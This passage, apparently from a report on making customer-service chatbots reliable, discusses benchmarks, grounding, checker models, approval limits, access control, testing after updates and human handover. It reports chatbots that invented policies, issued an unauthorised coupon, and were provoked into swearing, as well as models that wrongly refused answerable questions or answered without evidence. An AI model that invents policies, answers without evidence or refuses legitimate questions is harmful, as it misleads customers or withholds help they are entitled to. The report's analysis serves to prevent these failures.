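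*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four similar questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a group counted as correct only if the model answered all four questions correctly four times each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times. The second score would have been 91.5% if its errors had been independent, but it got nearly the same questions wrong each time.

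These figures do not give an error rate for customer service, because the researchers kept only questions that an earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But if errors cluster on particular questions, a shop learns more about its chatbot by asking a hundred different questions than by asking the same one a hundred times. Every customer who asks one of those questions may also get the same false answer, as several Cursor customers did.

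Rare errors, like rare bias, take many questions to find. If a shop checks its chatbot's answers to 300 randomly chosen questions and finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. It would need about 3,000 answers without an error to be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

### Keeping refunds, prices and offers correct

The surest way to prevent a chatbot from inventing a returns period is to have ordinary software display text that an employee has approved. The model only has to recognise that the customer is asking about returns. This is inferred from how the software works, as no published trial appears to have measured how many errors the method prevents in a live service. The model can still choose the wrong text, and someone has to keep the texts up to date, which Air Canada may have failed to do. Customers with unusual problems also get an answer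 that does not fit.

For other questions, the company can require the chatbot to base every answer on a current page and link to it. There is little direct evidence that this helps. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) compared three general AI tools on questions about a set of documents. Google's NotebookLM, which cites its sources, hallucinated in 2 of 15 answers, compared with 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini. With so few answers, chance could easily explain the difference. GOV.UK Chat also links to its sources, but GDS credits the chatbot's higher accuracy to its data scientists' work and to better models, so how much the links contributed is unknown. A link also does little for a customer who trusts the answer without checking it, as Moffatt's case showed.

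The requirement works only if the chatbot declines to answer when it finds no suitable page, but models can answer without evidence or refuse questions they should answer. Cho and colleagues had two older models answer 404 financial questions each. GPT-4o wrongly refused 186 times and answered without evidence 14 times, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly refused 3 times and answered without evidence 44 times.

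A second model can check each answer against the documents before the customer sees it. In Cho and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 recognised 81% of the hallucinations they had inserted and 97% of the correct answers. If 5% of a chatbot's answers were false, a checker with the same accuracy would let through false answers equal to about 1% of all answers, but it would also block correct ones equal to about 3%. Real hallucinations may be easier or harder to spot than inserted ones.

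This kind of care takes time. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* states that the chatbot took an average of 10.7 seconds to respond and answered 88% of the questions within its scope. Customers who find a company's chatbot slow or unhelpful can go elsewhere. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 3,566 customers and found them about three times more likely to use an outside AI tool than the company's own chatbot to resolve a service problem. The company has no control over an outside tool's answers about company policies.

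Large offers of money, such as BMW Toronto's, need an employee's approval because a single mistake can cost thousands. There seems to be no study of how many bad offers this catches. Approval also delays every sale, and an employee who approves two hundred offers a day may stop reading them. For small sums, a limit in the company's own code is cheaper. The British shop's ordering system did not accept the chatbot's 80% coupon, and a similar check could have stopped the chatbot from issuing it.

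### Protecting records and conversations

To keep one customer from seeing another's order, the shop needs the database to check who has logged in. Salesforce's tests showed that instructions to the model are a poor substitute. The check takes some programming and requires customers to log in, which is a nuisance for someone who has forgotten a password and an obstacle for a daughter handling her father's order. The shop can let the father authorise her, but the database has to record his permission.

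Deleting chat logs early limits the damage if someone leaves them exposed. If a shop has kept three years of chats at a steady volume, deleting everything older than 90 days removes about 92% of what a leak could expose. Early deletion does not make a leak less likely, and it destroys evidence. Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot 86 days after the chat, so an airline that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had no record to check it against. A company can keep disputed conversations longer, but only if the customer complains before they are deleted.

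### DPD and testing after changes

In January 2024 the chatbot of DPD, a delivery firm, failed to give Ashley Beauchamp useful help finding a missing parcel. He then got it to swear and criticise the company, and posted the conversation online. DPD told the BBC that the error followed a system update the day before. PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* notes that the firm took the chatbot down.

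DPD said it had used AI in its chat successfully for several years, but that record did not show how the updated version would behave. The firm did not publish what it had changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the earlier version would have refused to swear. Asking both versions to swear would have settled this in minutes.

A company can keep a list of questions with approved answers and test the chatbot on it before releasing any change to the model, the instructions or the policy pages. The list should include ordinary questions about refunds, requests for other people's data and attempts to provoke the chatbot. The company also needs to keep adding questions, because a chatbot that passes all the old ones can still fail on a new one.

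Sometimes the model behind a shop's chatbot changes even though the shop has done nothing. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their main comparison because Google had retired it and redirected requests to a newer version. Switching to a more expensive model doesn't guarantee consistency. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored 86% on the strictest measure and its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 81%, though a gap that small could be due to chance.

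Bias audits belong in the same routine, since an update can also change how a chatbot treats names and dialects. The audit of Amazon's Rufus found a fault that no single customer would notice. It did not include a second test after a repair, so it is less certain that audits lead to fairer answers. Audits take work, but a company with direct access to its own chatbot could automate much of it.

### AI labels and a quick route to a person

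Labeling a chatbot as AI can make customers more careful, but it does not make the answers more accurate, and there is little evidence of how often it leads customers to check them. The label can also greatly reduce sales. In a 2019 study, Xueming Luo and colleagues had a chatbot make sales calls to customers of a financial company, and purchases fell by about 80% when it identified itself as a machine at the start. The effect could be much smaller in customer service today, because people have since grown used to AI and may react differently when asking about a return than when receiving a sales call.

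The evidence on human help is better. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. The company randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer-service workers to supervise an AI system that handled standard problems. The other 345 answered every chat themselves. The AI shortened the standard chats by 17% and did not significantly change how many customers came back with the same problem, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

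The result depended on when and why a person took over. The table compares each type of AI chat with similar chats that a person handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length of chat | Customers returning within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 65% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |
| Software passed on a problem the AI could not solve | 44.1% | 19% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
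| Software passed on a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 41% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer, but uncertain | 0.52 lower |

Wang and colleagues conclude that help works when it comes early but often fails when it comes late. Workers who took over from the AI after a customer had become frustrated wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. The random assignment supports the overall results, but the comparison between the rows is weaker because the software grouped the angry customers in one row, while the matched human chats included customers of all kinds. Some of the angry customers would have been angry with a human too. The study measured satisfaction and repeat contacts, so it doesn't show how many answers were false.

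Most of the chats that people had to take over from the AI took longer than if a person had handled them from the start, so a quick route to a person adds time as well as wages. Across all chats, including those the AI never touched, the company still spent about 3% less time.

### Comparison with human staff

Human staff make mistakes too, but there are no good published figures for how often they misstate company policy. In the Taobao experiment, where people handled nearly all the chats, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within a week. Human service therefore often fails to settle a matter the first time, but the 43% is not an error rate, because a customer may return after a correct answer that did not solve the problem.

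*Major retailers' online chat functions give dodgy faulty goods advice*, by the British consumer group Which?, describes how its investigators asked the electronics shop Currys twice about a fridge that had failed after four months. One agent said they could have a replacement, but another wrongly suggested that they might have to pay for the repair. Such inconsistency is usually associated with language models, but Which? calls those who answered "agents", and they were probably employees. The group published examples rather than a random sample, so they don't show how often agents give wrong answers.

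People also get easy questions wrong. In Kelly and colleagues' study, individual human testers working without a calculator or the internet answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The best models scored higher than that on the full set in a single try. The testers were not customer-service staff, and they made different kinds of mistakes from the models, which had the most trouble with images, while people found images easiest.

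A fair comparison would give the same random sample of customers' questions to the chatbot and to trained staff, and have experts mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. A company that already keeps records of customers' conversations with both could do this at modest cost. The comparison would also need to count how many customers each wrong answer reaches, because a chatbot can give the wrong returns period to everyone who asks until somebody notices, whereas an employee who misremembers it misleads the customers on one shift.
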